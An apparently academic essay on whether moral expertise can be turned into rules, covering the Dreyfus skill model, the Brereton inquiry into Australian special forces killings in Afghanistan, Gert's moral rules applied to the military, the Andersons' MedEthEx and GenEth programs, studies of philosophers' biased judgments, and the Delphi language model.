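The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, thought it was a mistake to look for experts' rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a set speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver makes plans and chooses what to pay attention to, and a proficient one sees at once what matters but still has to think about what to do. An expert just does what normally works. In their view, an expert who is asked for rules will go back to the ones he learned as a beginner, so writing them down only records how a beginner works.

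Their most telling example comes from the US Air Force, where instructor pilots taught trainees a rule for scanning the cockpit instruments and believed they still followed it themselves. Psychologists tracked the instructors' eye movements in simulated flights and found that the instructors were not following this rule or any other the psychologists could identify.

In the essay *What Is Morality?* (1990), the brothers similarly claimed that morally mature people usually respond well to a situation without consulting principles. This is close to McDowell's picture of the virtuous person.

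The Army interviews provide a partial reply. Beginners learn the rule "Pass on orders as if they were your own," but the company commanders described exceptions they had discovered on the job, rather than simply reverting to what the Army had taught them. The most senior officers also reported the most lessons, though they may just have had more practice at talking about leadership.

The pilots' eye movements show that the instructors were wrong about which rule described what they themselves did, as native speakers often are about grammar. They also leave open the possibility that some rule could describe what experts do.

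Klein and MacGregor agree with the Dreyfuses that a catalogue of facts and procedures can't capture expertise. They still think it is worth recording what experts notice, because other people can learn from it. A trainee who hears about the billboard knows to look up at the next fire, even though she can't yet judge how long a billboard's supports will last. So the Dreyfus argument is a good reason not to expect rules that someone could apply mechanically, but experts are still worth interviewing.

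The brothers also said that people become experts by caring about the results of what they do, and that someone learning ethics must feel the satisfaction or regret that is socially appropriate. A driver who takes a bend too fast ends up in a ditch whatever his friends think of him. But if a young soldier shoots a prisoner and the men he most admires congratulate him, he gets the kind of feedback that builds a skill, and it teaches him that shooting prisoners is right.

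### Four kinds of code

Special forces are small units that armed forces select and train for unusually dangerous or secret missions. Their members live under several sets of standards at once:

- The law of war consists of treaties and customs that bind all armed forces. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, lists three related principles for conduct in war: attack only legitimate targets, use proportionate force, and make clear who is responsible for what.
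- Rules of engagement are orders about when troops may use force in a particular operation. They may be stricter than the law but can't permit what it forbids.
- A published creed states a unit's ideals. US Army Rangers, for instance, recite the line "Never shall I fail my comrades".
- The unwritten code consists of what members in fact praise, tolerate and punish among themselves.

Official documents can be vague about ethics even when they demand a lot. For example, Bain mentions a US Defense Department directive that holds everyone to the highest standards of ethical conduct but doesn't define them.

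A patrol might capture a farmer with a radio and suspect him of reporting its movements. The law of war forbids the soldiers to kill him. Their rules of engagement may specify when they can detain someone, and their creed requires them to be loyal to each other. If the sergeant decides to shoot the man anyway, the unit's unwritten code will largely determine whether anyone objects and what happens to a soldier who does. The moral code the unit actually follows may therefore differ from all its written rules.

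### Two inquiries in 2020

General Richard Clarke, the head of US Special Operations Command, ordered a review of its culture and ethics in August 2019 after a series of scandals. In one, an Army sergeant died in Mali after other American special operations troops attacked him in his quarters. The reviewers held 55 sessions with more than 2,000 people and published their findings in January 2020.

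The American special forces command's review of itself did not find a systemic ethics problem, but it did find that the command's focus on deploying forces and completing missions had sometimes harmed leadership, discipline and accountability. After almost two decades of continuous deployments, leaders were spending too little time guiding and supervising junior troops. Because the command was reviewing itself, and examined its culture rather than particular crimes, the review is weak evidence about how often American special forces broke the law.

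The Australian inquiry examined particular killings. Paul Brereton, a judge and a major general in the army reserve, spent four years investigating what Australian special forces did in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016. His team interviewed 423 witnesses and examined more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images. The government published a censored version of his report in November 2020.

Brereton found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and treated two others cruelly. He linked 25 current or former members of the armed forces to these acts, as perpetrators or accessories, and recommended that police investigate 19 people. His inquiry was not a criminal court and made no findings of guilt. But he said these were not debatable decisions made in the heat of battle. The victims were prisoners, farmers and others who were not fighting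 or had stopped.

Angus Campbell, then the head of Australia's armed forces, said that everyone the Brereton inquiry spoke to had thoroughly understood the law of war and the rules of engagement. But some patrols followed other standards. The inquiry found credible information that patrol commanders had told new soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then put a weapon or a radio beside the body and agreed on a cover story.

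Soldiers called these planted objects "throwdowns". Brereton thought the practice probably began as a way to avoid awkward questions when someone they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Soldiers later used it to conceal murder. The casuists also moved step by step from easy cases to harder ones. But they published their reasoning, so people like Pascal could attack it, whereas nobody outside the patrols had a chance to object to throwdowns.

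Brereton traced most of the trouble to the corporals and sergeants who commanded patrols. Young soldiers who had worked for years to join the Special Air Service Regiment, Australia's most prestigious unit, revered these men. Brereton criticised a "warrior culture" that gave some patrol commanders more influence than the officers above them. Soldiers who wanted to report what they had seen faced pressure to keep quiet.

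The army disbanded one of the regiment's squadrons, and in 2021 the government set up an office to investigate possible crimes. In 2023, police charged a former member of the regiment with the war crime of murder. The same year, Ben Roberts-Smith, who holds Australia's highest award for bravery, lost a defamation case against newspapers that had accused him of war crimes. The judge found it more likely than not that he had been involved in the murder of four unarmed Afghans. Roberts-Smith denies this, but he lost his appeal in 2025. A civil judgment is not a criminal conviction. In 2024, the defence minister took medals away from several officers who had held command during the period Brereton investigated. Britain has also opened a public inquiry into killings by its special forces in Afghanistan.

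### Whose practice to copy

Someone who wanted to learn the moral code of Australia's special forces in 2012 would probably have asked to meet the most respected patrol commanders. They had years of combat experience, their juniors wanted to be like them, and some had medals. An interviewer using Klein's questions might have learned a great deal from them about how to search a compound. If they had been frank, she might also have written down the rule "If you have shot an unarmed man, then put a radio beside him, because otherwise there will be an investigation."

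The Army's test would not have caught the problem. It gives higher scores to people who agree with successful officers, and its makers checked it against the opinions of colleagues. If the successful men in a unit plant weapons and their colleagues admire them for it, answers that favour planting weapons will score well, and the colleagues' opinions will seem to confirm the scores. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service are poor guides even to technical skill. They are worse guides to moral judgment, since a man may win promotion partly because he gets results and doesn't ask questions.

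Somebody therefore has to choose whose practice to copy, and the reasons for that choice must come from outside the group. The same is true of priests and professional ethicists, but their mistakes are easier to discover than those of special forces soldiers who work at night in remote valleys and write their own reports.

Choosing good soldiers to interview takes much less knowledge than doing their job, so an interviewer can pick them out without already knowing all the moral rules they could teach. A civilian who could not lead a patrol still knows that it is wrong to shoot a man whose hands are tied. A few firm prohibitions, such as those in the law of war, are enough to rule out the worst sources. It also helps to ask people who bear the consequences, such as Afghan villagers, who could have said a lot about which patrols behaved decently.

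Once an interviewer has ruled out the worst sources, the rest are worth talking to because some soldiers have held back from killing when it might have meant their own deaths, whereas people who judge trolley cases risk nothing. In June 2005, goatherds stumbled on four US Navy SEALs hiding on a mountain in Afghanistan. According to *Lone Survivor* (2007), by Marcus Luttrell, one of the four, they discussed killing the goatherds to stop them from alerting the Taliban, and then let them go. Fighters attacked the team later that day and killed the other three men. They also shot down a helicopter that was coming to help, killing all sixteen people on board. Afghan villagers took Luttrell in and refused to hand him over, because their unwritten code obliges them to protect a guest.

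Luttrell later wrote that letting the goatherds go was a terrible mistake. If an interviewer asked him for a rule, he might give one that condemns what he did. Someone who studied his conduct on the mountain would infer the opposite rule. We can't use his expertise to choose between the two, but we can use the law of war, which forbids killing civilians to keep a position secret.

Soldiers like these can explain how to hold back, which lawyers usually can't. An interviewer could ask a sergeant who nearly fired on a man one night what the man was carrying, why the sergeant waited, and what he would have done if the man had kept walking. The answers might help a nineteen-year-old soldier tell a shovel from a rifle in bad light, which he could not learn just from a rule against shooting farmers. Special forces soldiers also gave Brereton much of his evidence. Members of a unit seldom hold only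 its unwritten code, and those who spoke up had kept to a better one despite heavy pressure from people they depended on.

### Gert's ten rules in uniform

Matthew Hallgarth, a US Air Force major, took the opposite approach, starting from general rules and asking whether they work for soldiers. Hallgarth (2003), in *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics*, applies a general theory of morality that its author, the philosopher Bernard Gert, had already used on medical cases. Gert believed that all moral agents share one moral system and use it as speakers use grammar, usually without being able to describe it. He tried to describe it in ten rules:

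1. Do not kill.
2. Do not cause pain.
3. Do not disable.
4. Do not deprive of freedom.
5. Do not deprive of pleasure.
6. Do not deceive.
7. Keep your promises.
8. Do not cheat.
9. Obey the law.
10. Do your duty.

Breaking any of the first five rules always harms someone. Breaking one of the others once may be harmless, but people would suffer if it became common. "Do not steal" is missing because Gert thought that some societies might have no private property. Hallgarth finds this hard to believe and points out that even in a commune someone could take more than his share of the food.

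None of the rules is absolute, so Gert needed a way to judge exceptions. One first establishes the morally relevant facts, then asks whether impartial people could accept everyone knowing that this kind of violation is allowed. If they would all accept it, the violation is strongly justified, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to save a life. If none would, it is unjustified. If they would disagree, it is weakly justified, and the authorities may still punish it. Hallgarth explains that if they could not, a government could enforce only laws that every reasonable person supported.

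This procedure works well on the practices Brereton described. A planted radio fools investigators only as long as they don't know that soldiers plant radios, so nobody could want the practice to be both allowed and widely known. Gert's rules also protect an Afghan farmer as much as a comrade, which the code of some patrols did not. The procedure helps judge the officers' advice to blame an unreasonable order on the system. If soldiers knew that commanders were free to do this, they would stop believing the excuse, and it would no longer protect anyone's credibility. Waiting to report a missing item is harder to judge because reasonable officers could disagree about it. It would be weakly justified at best, and a captain would still have to decide for himself.

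"Do your duty" creates a different problem. Applying it to a soldier requires knowing what a soldier's duties are, and Hallgarth has to look to military law, regulations and tradition to find out. Much of what armies do in war also breaks the first rule on the list, so judging it depends almost entirely on the procedure for exceptions. That procedure requires estimates that may be impossible to make. Hallgarth gives the example of General Eisenhower's decision to invade Normandy in 1944, which depended on weather, intelligence, supplies and tides. Even with a staff and time to think, Eisenhower could hardly have calculated how much harm the invasion would cause or prevent.

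People in a fight have no time for either step. Hallgarth compares them to firefighters, who have to rely on intuitions developed through training and experience, and he thinks it makes little sense to work through a set procedure in such conditions. He concludes that success in applying Gert's theory to the military is "possible but limited". Its best use may be in training, because he thinks beginners need something like a checklist until they have absorbed good habits. In Australia's special forces, recruits learned the law of war before they joined a patrol, but some then learned otherwise from their sergeants.

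## A program that turns ethicists' verdicts into rules

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a rule for resolving the conflicts between duties that Ross had left to judgment. They collected ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and had a computer program search for a rule that fitted them, rather than asking the ethicists to state one. Their programs are now part of the subject's history, but they are simple enough that anyone can check the steps by hand.

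Anderson, Anderson and Armen's first program, Jeremy, applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and picked the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they rejected this theory because it could justify killing one unimportant person to save five. They preferred Ross's list of duties, but complained that someone who settles conflicts between duties by intuition can rationalise whatever he feels like doing.

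### Four patients who refused treatment

Their next program, MedEthEx, dealt with a single question. If a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a doctor has recommended, should the doctor try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final?

The program used three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The harm at stake could be none, some or severe, and so could the benefit. The patient's decision could be fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and the program received verdicts on four of them:

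| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs | Severe | Great | Yes | Accept |
| 2. A drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | None | Some | No | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
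| 4. Simple surgery on a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | None | Great | No | Try again |

The verdicts came from the project's ethicist and from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The program produced a rule that covers all 18 combinations. In plain English, the doctor should try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great benefit. Otherwise she should accept it.

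Four cases can support such a rule because most of the other fourteen verdicts follow from common sense. If the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, she should also accept one when less is at stake. This settles eight combinations. Similar comparisons with the second and third patients settle four more.

The two remaining combinations both involve a treatment that would prevent harm but bring no further benefit, and a patient whose refusal isn't fully autonomous. Under the rule, the answer in both is to try again. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and colleagues regard such extensions as safe until somebody finds a case that contradicts them.

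### Why the program didn't use weights

MedEthEx found its rule by inductive logic programming. In this technique, a program receives true and false examples of a relation and searches for logical rules that cover all the true examples and none of the false ones. For MedEthEx, the relation was "is ethically preferable to".

Anderson and colleagues say that giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores, though simpler, can't capture how the duties interact, and their own numbers support this. They scored each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction. For the man who refuses the antibiotic, accepting his decision scores −2 for avoiding harm, −2 for doing good and 2 for autonomy. Trying again scores 2, 2 and −1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives −4, −4 and 3, where positive numbers favour accepting.

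Autonomy outweighs the other two duties here only if 3 times its weight is more than 4 times their combined weight. For the man who denies that he has cancer, trying again scores 2 higher on each of the other two duties and 2 lower on autonomy, so autonomy must weigh less than the other two combined. No positive weights can meet both conditions.

However, the kind of rule that fits the ethicists' verdicts can depend on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 5 instead of 2, weights of 1 for avoiding harm, 1 for doing good and 1.5 for autonomy would give the right verdict on all four patients.

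### Teaching a car when to take over

MedEthEx came with a fixed list of duties and scores. Its successor, GenEth, builds both from scratch in a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson described the program in *GenEth* (2014) and published an expanded account in 2018.

The ethicist describes a case with two possible actions and says which is better. She names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and enters how far each is present or absent. For each feature, the program infers a duty to maximise or minimise it and gives each action a score on that duty. It then represents the case as the better action's scores minus the other's.

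Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. There are five duties, always in the same order: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. The first four cases look like this:

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
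| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay, with another vehicle close behind and no room to change lanes | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |

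A principle, in GenEth, is a list of alternative sets of minimum scores. One action is better than another if the difference between them meets every minimum in at least one set. The program looks for a principle as follows:

1. Reverse each of the ethicist's verdicts to get a wrong verdict. For Case 1, this is (0, 0, −2, 0, 0).
2. Set every minimum as low as it can go, so that all the verdicts qualify, right and wrong.
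3. Raise the minimums until no wrong verdict qualifies.
4. If this has shut out a right verdict, add another set of minimums that lets it in but still keeps the wrong ones out. Repeat until every right verdict qualifies.

After Case 1, the program only needs to raise the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1. Case 2 contradicts this rule, because taking control is better even though its difference on autonomy is −2. The program therefore starts again and finds two sets of minimums. An action is now better if its difference is at least 1 on staying in lane, or at least −1 on both staying in lane and autonomy.

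The third case already fits that rule, so the rule stays the same. The ethicist has just added speed and harm to the list of duties, but the rule doesn't include them yet. It leaves the driver in control because that respects his autonomy, and it would do the same if he were speeding for fun. It gives the right verdict without the reason, like the rule about excusing anyone who rings from a hospital.

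Case 4 needs a wider range of scores for collisions and harm, and produces a principle with three sets of minimums:

- at least 1 on staying in lane; or
- at least −1 on staying in lane, −1 on autonomy and −3 on preventing harm; or
- at least 1 on preventing collisions.

These minimums admit all four right verdicts and shut out all four wrong ones.

### A pedestrian in the road

In Case 6, a person is in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake. The ethicist judges that the car should take control, with a difference of (0, 0, −2, 0, 2).

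Anderson and Anderson don't report how the four-case principle would handle this, but we can work it out from their numbers. Taking control meets none of the three sets, because it scores 0 on staying in lane, which rules out the first, −2 on autonomy, which rules out the second, and 0 on preventing collisions, which rules out the third. Leaving the driver in control is the reverse, (0, 0, 2, 0, −2). This meets the second set, because 0 is above −1, 2 is above −1 and −2 is above −3. The principle therefore favours leaving the driver in control, even though he will run the pedestrian over.

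The cause is the −3. The program raised that minimum just far enough to exclude the wrong verdict about the bale of hay, which scored −4 on preventing harm, and had no reason to raise it further. It didn't help that the danger to the pedestrian counts for only half as much as the danger to the driver in Case 4, or that hitting a pedestrian apparently doesn't count as a collision. (Elsewhere in the paper, Anderson and Anderson explain collisions as damage to vehicles.) Someone else could reasonably have scored either duty differently:

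| Collision difference for taking control | Harm difference for taking control | What the four-case principle implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (the paper's scores) | Leaving the driver in control is better |
| 0 | 4 | Neither action is better |
| 2 | 2 | Each action is better than the other |
| 2 | 4 | Taking control is better |

All four rows describe the same pedestrian and the same driver. Only the last gives the ethicist's verdict.

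The program also gets Case 5 wrong until the ethicist enters it. In that case, a driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason. With all six cases, the program finds a principle with five sets of minimums. One set requires only a score of at least 1 on preventing harm, which covers the case with the pedestrian. In Anderson and Anderson's summary of the new principle, a car should stay in its lane and avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

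The six-case principle still goes wrong in simple situations. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to miss a child, and the automatic controls would pull the car back into the lane. Under the principle, the car should take control because that does better on staying in lane, which is enough by itself to make it the better action. But leaving the driver alone does better on preventing harm, which is also enough. Each action therefore comes out better than the other, although the Andersons want to use such principles to rank a machine's possible actions from best to worst.

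They would reply that somebody should enter the child as Case 7. They admit that a principle from so few cases doesn't cover everything a car might face, and call its verdicts on untested cases provisional. This is reasonable for software that an ethicist is still working on. But the error about the pedestrian was found only because someone thought of that case, and McDowell claimed that there would always be another such case.

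### The Ethical Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. The Andersons' simpler Ethical Turing Test gives ethicists and the program the same dilemmas and measures how often they choose the same action.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about four subjects: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, giving 140 answers, of which 123, or about 88%, matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists gave the same answer as the program, and on 17 all five did.

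These figures overstate the program's success. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, and the least convinced agreed on 75%. Someone who tossed a coin between two actions would agree with the ethicists about half the time. About 60% of the questions, including six of the eight on driving, came from the cases that had produced the rules. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, but it is little evidence that the rule works in new cases.

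The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the subject of MedEthEx. In 2006 the Andersons had chosen medical ethics partly because they thought its experts agreed more than those in other fields. In 2014 they said that machines were unlikely to handle decisions about refused treatment anyway, because the question was too sensitive.

Anderson and Anderson suggest that agreement would improve if the questions made the relevant features more explicit. It probably would, because the ethicists would then be reading something closer to the scores. But a nurse sees a patient without being given scores, so we would learn less from a test with more explicit questions about whether the rule helps her.

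### Deciding what to score

Anyone who can subtract can apply one of these principles, even without a moral sense. No code in medicine or the army has come closer to mechanical application, though somebody must first supply the scores.

In the medical cases, most of the moral judgment goes into the scoring. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous only if the patient understands his situation, is free from outside pressures such as a lack of money, and is free from internal ones such as pain, irrational fears or values that are likely to change. The man with religious objections to antibiotics meets this standard, but the man who has resigned himself to being an outcast does not. MedEthEx worked out the scores from the user's answers to a series of questions, so the user still had to make these judgments. A doctor who thought that both men had simply made peace with their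 lives would score them alike, and under the rule she would then have to accept both refusals.

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist can then change a verdict, widen the range of scores or add a new feature. In one of the Andersons' examples, a patient declines a pill that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify anyone. Another patient is offered the same pill but doesn't respond, and the right action is to notify someone. The two cases had the same scores, so the ethicist added a duty to maximise interaction. This was sensible, since a silent patient may be ill.

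But people can always find some difference between two cases, so a contradiction never forces them to give up a verdict. Dancy worried that people would look for such differences to excuse themselves, and GenEth has no way to distinguish a real moral difference from a convenient one. It also can't represent every difference. Under a principle made of minimums, a higher score never counts against an action, which rules out holism about the features the principle lists.

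Anderson and Anderson answer that when two ethicists reach different verdicts, the program shows whether the ethicists named different features, scored them differently or ranked them differently. They add that machines shouldn't make decisions in cases where ethicists really disagree.

The first part of this defence is convincing. Two doctors who disagree about the man with the growth on his face might find that they rank the duties the same way but disagree about whether he is depressed, which a psychiatrist could help them with. Jonsen wanted people to criticise each other's exceptions, and it is easier to criticise a −1 on a screen than an unexplained hunch. The second part is weaker. The car keeps moving while the ethicists argue, and *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) points out that a machine's failure to choose is itself a choice. (This is J. N. Hooker,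 not the Brad Hooker who compared Patty with Gerry.)

Hooker and Kim also object to putting a number on autonomy. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison by testifying falsely against her, which pleases the press and raises the share price. If ten thousand shareholders gain one point each, they argue, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh their gains, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a good objection to adding up weighted scores, but it doesn't work against a rule made of minimums, because one set of minimums can require a high score on autonomy and ignore benefits altogether. This is how MedEthEx's rule protects the man who refuses the antibiotic.

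### Robots and chat monitors

The Andersons later used such principles in robots. In an article for Scientific American, they described one that decided how often to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to accept a refusal. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report using the method in a simulated and a real robot designed to care for old people. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the features in this later robot's principle include keeping commitments, staying ready for work, minimising harm and preventing immobility. The robot can explain a choice by stating how two actions compared on each feature.

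*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) applies inductive logic programming to conversations with customers. The designers turn written codes of conduct into logical rules, and when no rule fits a case, the system learns a new one from examples. The program therefore only fills gaps in a code that people have written, rather than producing the whole code. Researchers have since put much more effort into training language models on large collections of moral judgments.

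### Are ethicists good judges?

These rules can only be as good as the verdicts behind them. In a passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons say they relied on ethicists because expertise comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Their claim is plausible, but there is evidence against it.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in varying order. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected the principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Among the philosophers, 62% of those who read a case like Denise's before one like Frank's accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who read them in the reverse order. Some may have chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

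One could object that this study gave philosophers too little chance to use their expertise. So Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

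Each person rated two acts. One was turning a boxcar onto a side track, as Denise does, and the other was either pushing a man in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people gave turning the boxcar an average rating of 3.2 when they read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other participants. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same rating if they read about the side track first, and 56% did if they read about it second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that their judgments were more stable.

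The same people also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. Among the non-philosophers, 83% and 43% did. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or already had settled opinions about them, did no better than other philosophers. Being told to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but made neither effect smaller.

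Unlike in 2012, the order of the cases made no real difference to whether philosophers accepted double effect. Of those who read about the side track first, 59% accepted it, compared with 62% of those who read about it second. So the evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

The wording of the disease question may matter for a good reason. If "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200, the safe option really is more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have mattered just as much in the second question people saw, but it mattered less. Experts, who knew the numbers were meant to be exact, should also have been less affected.

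Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five known biases and found results slightly more favorable to the experts. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more readily that he should do it when the question mentioned the swimmers' rescue than when it mentioned the fisherman's death. The philosophers' answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings. But the disease problem swayed both groups, and the overall difference between them was not statistically significant. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the shark result would not be statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects at once.

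The best defence of ethicists is that none of these studies let them do their job. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, argues that their skill lies in considering a case alongside others and in light of the theories it is supposed to test. They also revise their first verdicts when a well-supported principle or a colleague's criticism gives them reason to. On this view, a questionnaire records only the first reactions that ethicists would go on to examine. Kauppinen concedes that ethicists lack the clear and immediate feedback that trains experts in many other fields.

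This reply partly helps the Andersons. GenEth keeps earlier cases, checks new verdicts against them and lets the ethicist change her mind, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire moves on to the next question. But GenEth reports a contradiction only when cases with the same scores get opposite verdicts. An ethicist who has just approved of turning the boxcar may condemn the push and add a feature to explain the difference. If she had considered the push first, she might have condemned both, and the program would not have prompted her for that feature. The order of the cases could therefore affect which duties end up in the rule.

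Hooker and Kim would rather not rely on intuitions at all. They propose a test taken from Kant, under which an action is acceptable only if the reasons for it would still make sense if everyone with those reasons did the same. An ambulance driver who turns on his siren because he is late for a meeting fails this test, since the city would stop the practice if every ambulance driver used the siren whenever it was important to be on time. He could try to narrow his reason to being late for a meeting with his boss in heavy traffic, which seldom happens. Hooker and Kim reply that this isn't his real reason if he would also use the siren to collect his children from day care. They are probably right, but somebody has to judge what he would do before applying the test.

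## Language models trained on judgments and on written principles

GenEth can learn from a case only after an ethicist has turned it into numbers. A language model, a program trained to predict text, can take the case as an ordinary sentence. To give such a model a moral code, developers have either trained it on a huge number of verdicts without stating a rule, or written down how it should behave and trained it on that description.

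### Delphi's 1.7 million verdicts

In 1951 John Rawls suggested that a philosopher could collect many people's judgments about many cases and look for the patterns behind them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues tried to do this by computer in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations from four existing collections. Most of the judgments came from educated white Americans who did small online jobs for pay.

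The researchers expanded these people's judgments into 1.7 million examples by rewording them, combining actions with different contexts and reversing statements. For example, if someone had said that it is kind to protect other people's feelings, Delphi also learned to reject the claim that doing so is rude.

Delphi's answers change with the details. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Nobody gave it a rule about which purposes excuse killing an animal. Jiang and colleagues tested it on judgments from the same collections that they had held back from training, and its answers matched 92.8% of them. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched 79.5%.

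Delphi reached most of this accuracy with very little moral training. It scored 86.9% when trained on fewer than 2,000 examples, a thousandth of the full set. It had probably learned much of what it needed from ordinary writing before its training on moral judgments began.

The researchers also wrote 259 situations that added details to simple acts. The details always moved Delphi's judgment in the same direction as people's, but its judgments matched people's in both direction and size only 74.5% of the time. The trolley principles were likewise better at comparing acts than at predicting the verdict on a single act.

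Some of Delphi's mistakes were ridiculous. The Carnegie Council reports its answers about spending on Christmas presents for one's own children: $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. Anyone who understood what is wrong with waste would have objected to a smaller sum. Visitors to the public website also got it to produce answers approving of racism and genocide, and Delphi's makers added a disclaimer within days.

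Other mistakes came from the people who supplied the judgments. Delphi classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many Indians find it offensive. To measure prejudice, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of these sentences, most often those about poor or homeless people. The researchers counted every contradiction as bias, which is a little harsh, because denying that North Koreans have a certain right might mean only that their government ignores it. When the researchers wrote that people *should* have the right, the error rate fell to 0.2%.

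Jiang and colleagues think a machine needs explicit rules as well as examples, and they tried adding the ten rules that Bernard Gert proposed. Their combined system works roughly like this:

1. Reword the situation in several ways and break it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" contains "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Get Delphi's verdict on each version and each part.
3. Check the situation against Gert's rules, such as "do not kill".
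4. Mark which of these verdicts conflict.
5. Choose the overall verdict that fits best with the rest.

With the rules, accuracy rose by 3.7% on provocative questions from the public website and fell by 2% on ordinary ones. The gain was on the kind of question to which Delphi had given embarrassing answers, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. This fits Wallace's suggestion that principles may only set limits.

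### Jumping the queue

The judgments in Delphi's main test were much like the ones it had learned from. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) used stranger cases in *When to Make Exceptions*. They collected 148 short stories in which somebody has a reason to break a rule, and compared models' answers with those of people living in the United States. The table shows some of the people's answers.

| Rule | Case | People who would allow it |
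|---|---|---|
| Don't cut in line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| Don't cut in line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| Leave other people's property alone | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter | 87% |
| Leave other people's property alone | A stranger offers Hank $100 to break all his neighbour's windows | 3% |
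| Don't cannonball into the camp pool, because the noise distracts children in the art tent | A bee is attacking a girl, who needs to get into the water quickly | 70% |
| Don't cannonball into the camp pool, because the splashes ruin the art | A girl is so small that she makes little noise, but she still makes a big splash | 32% |

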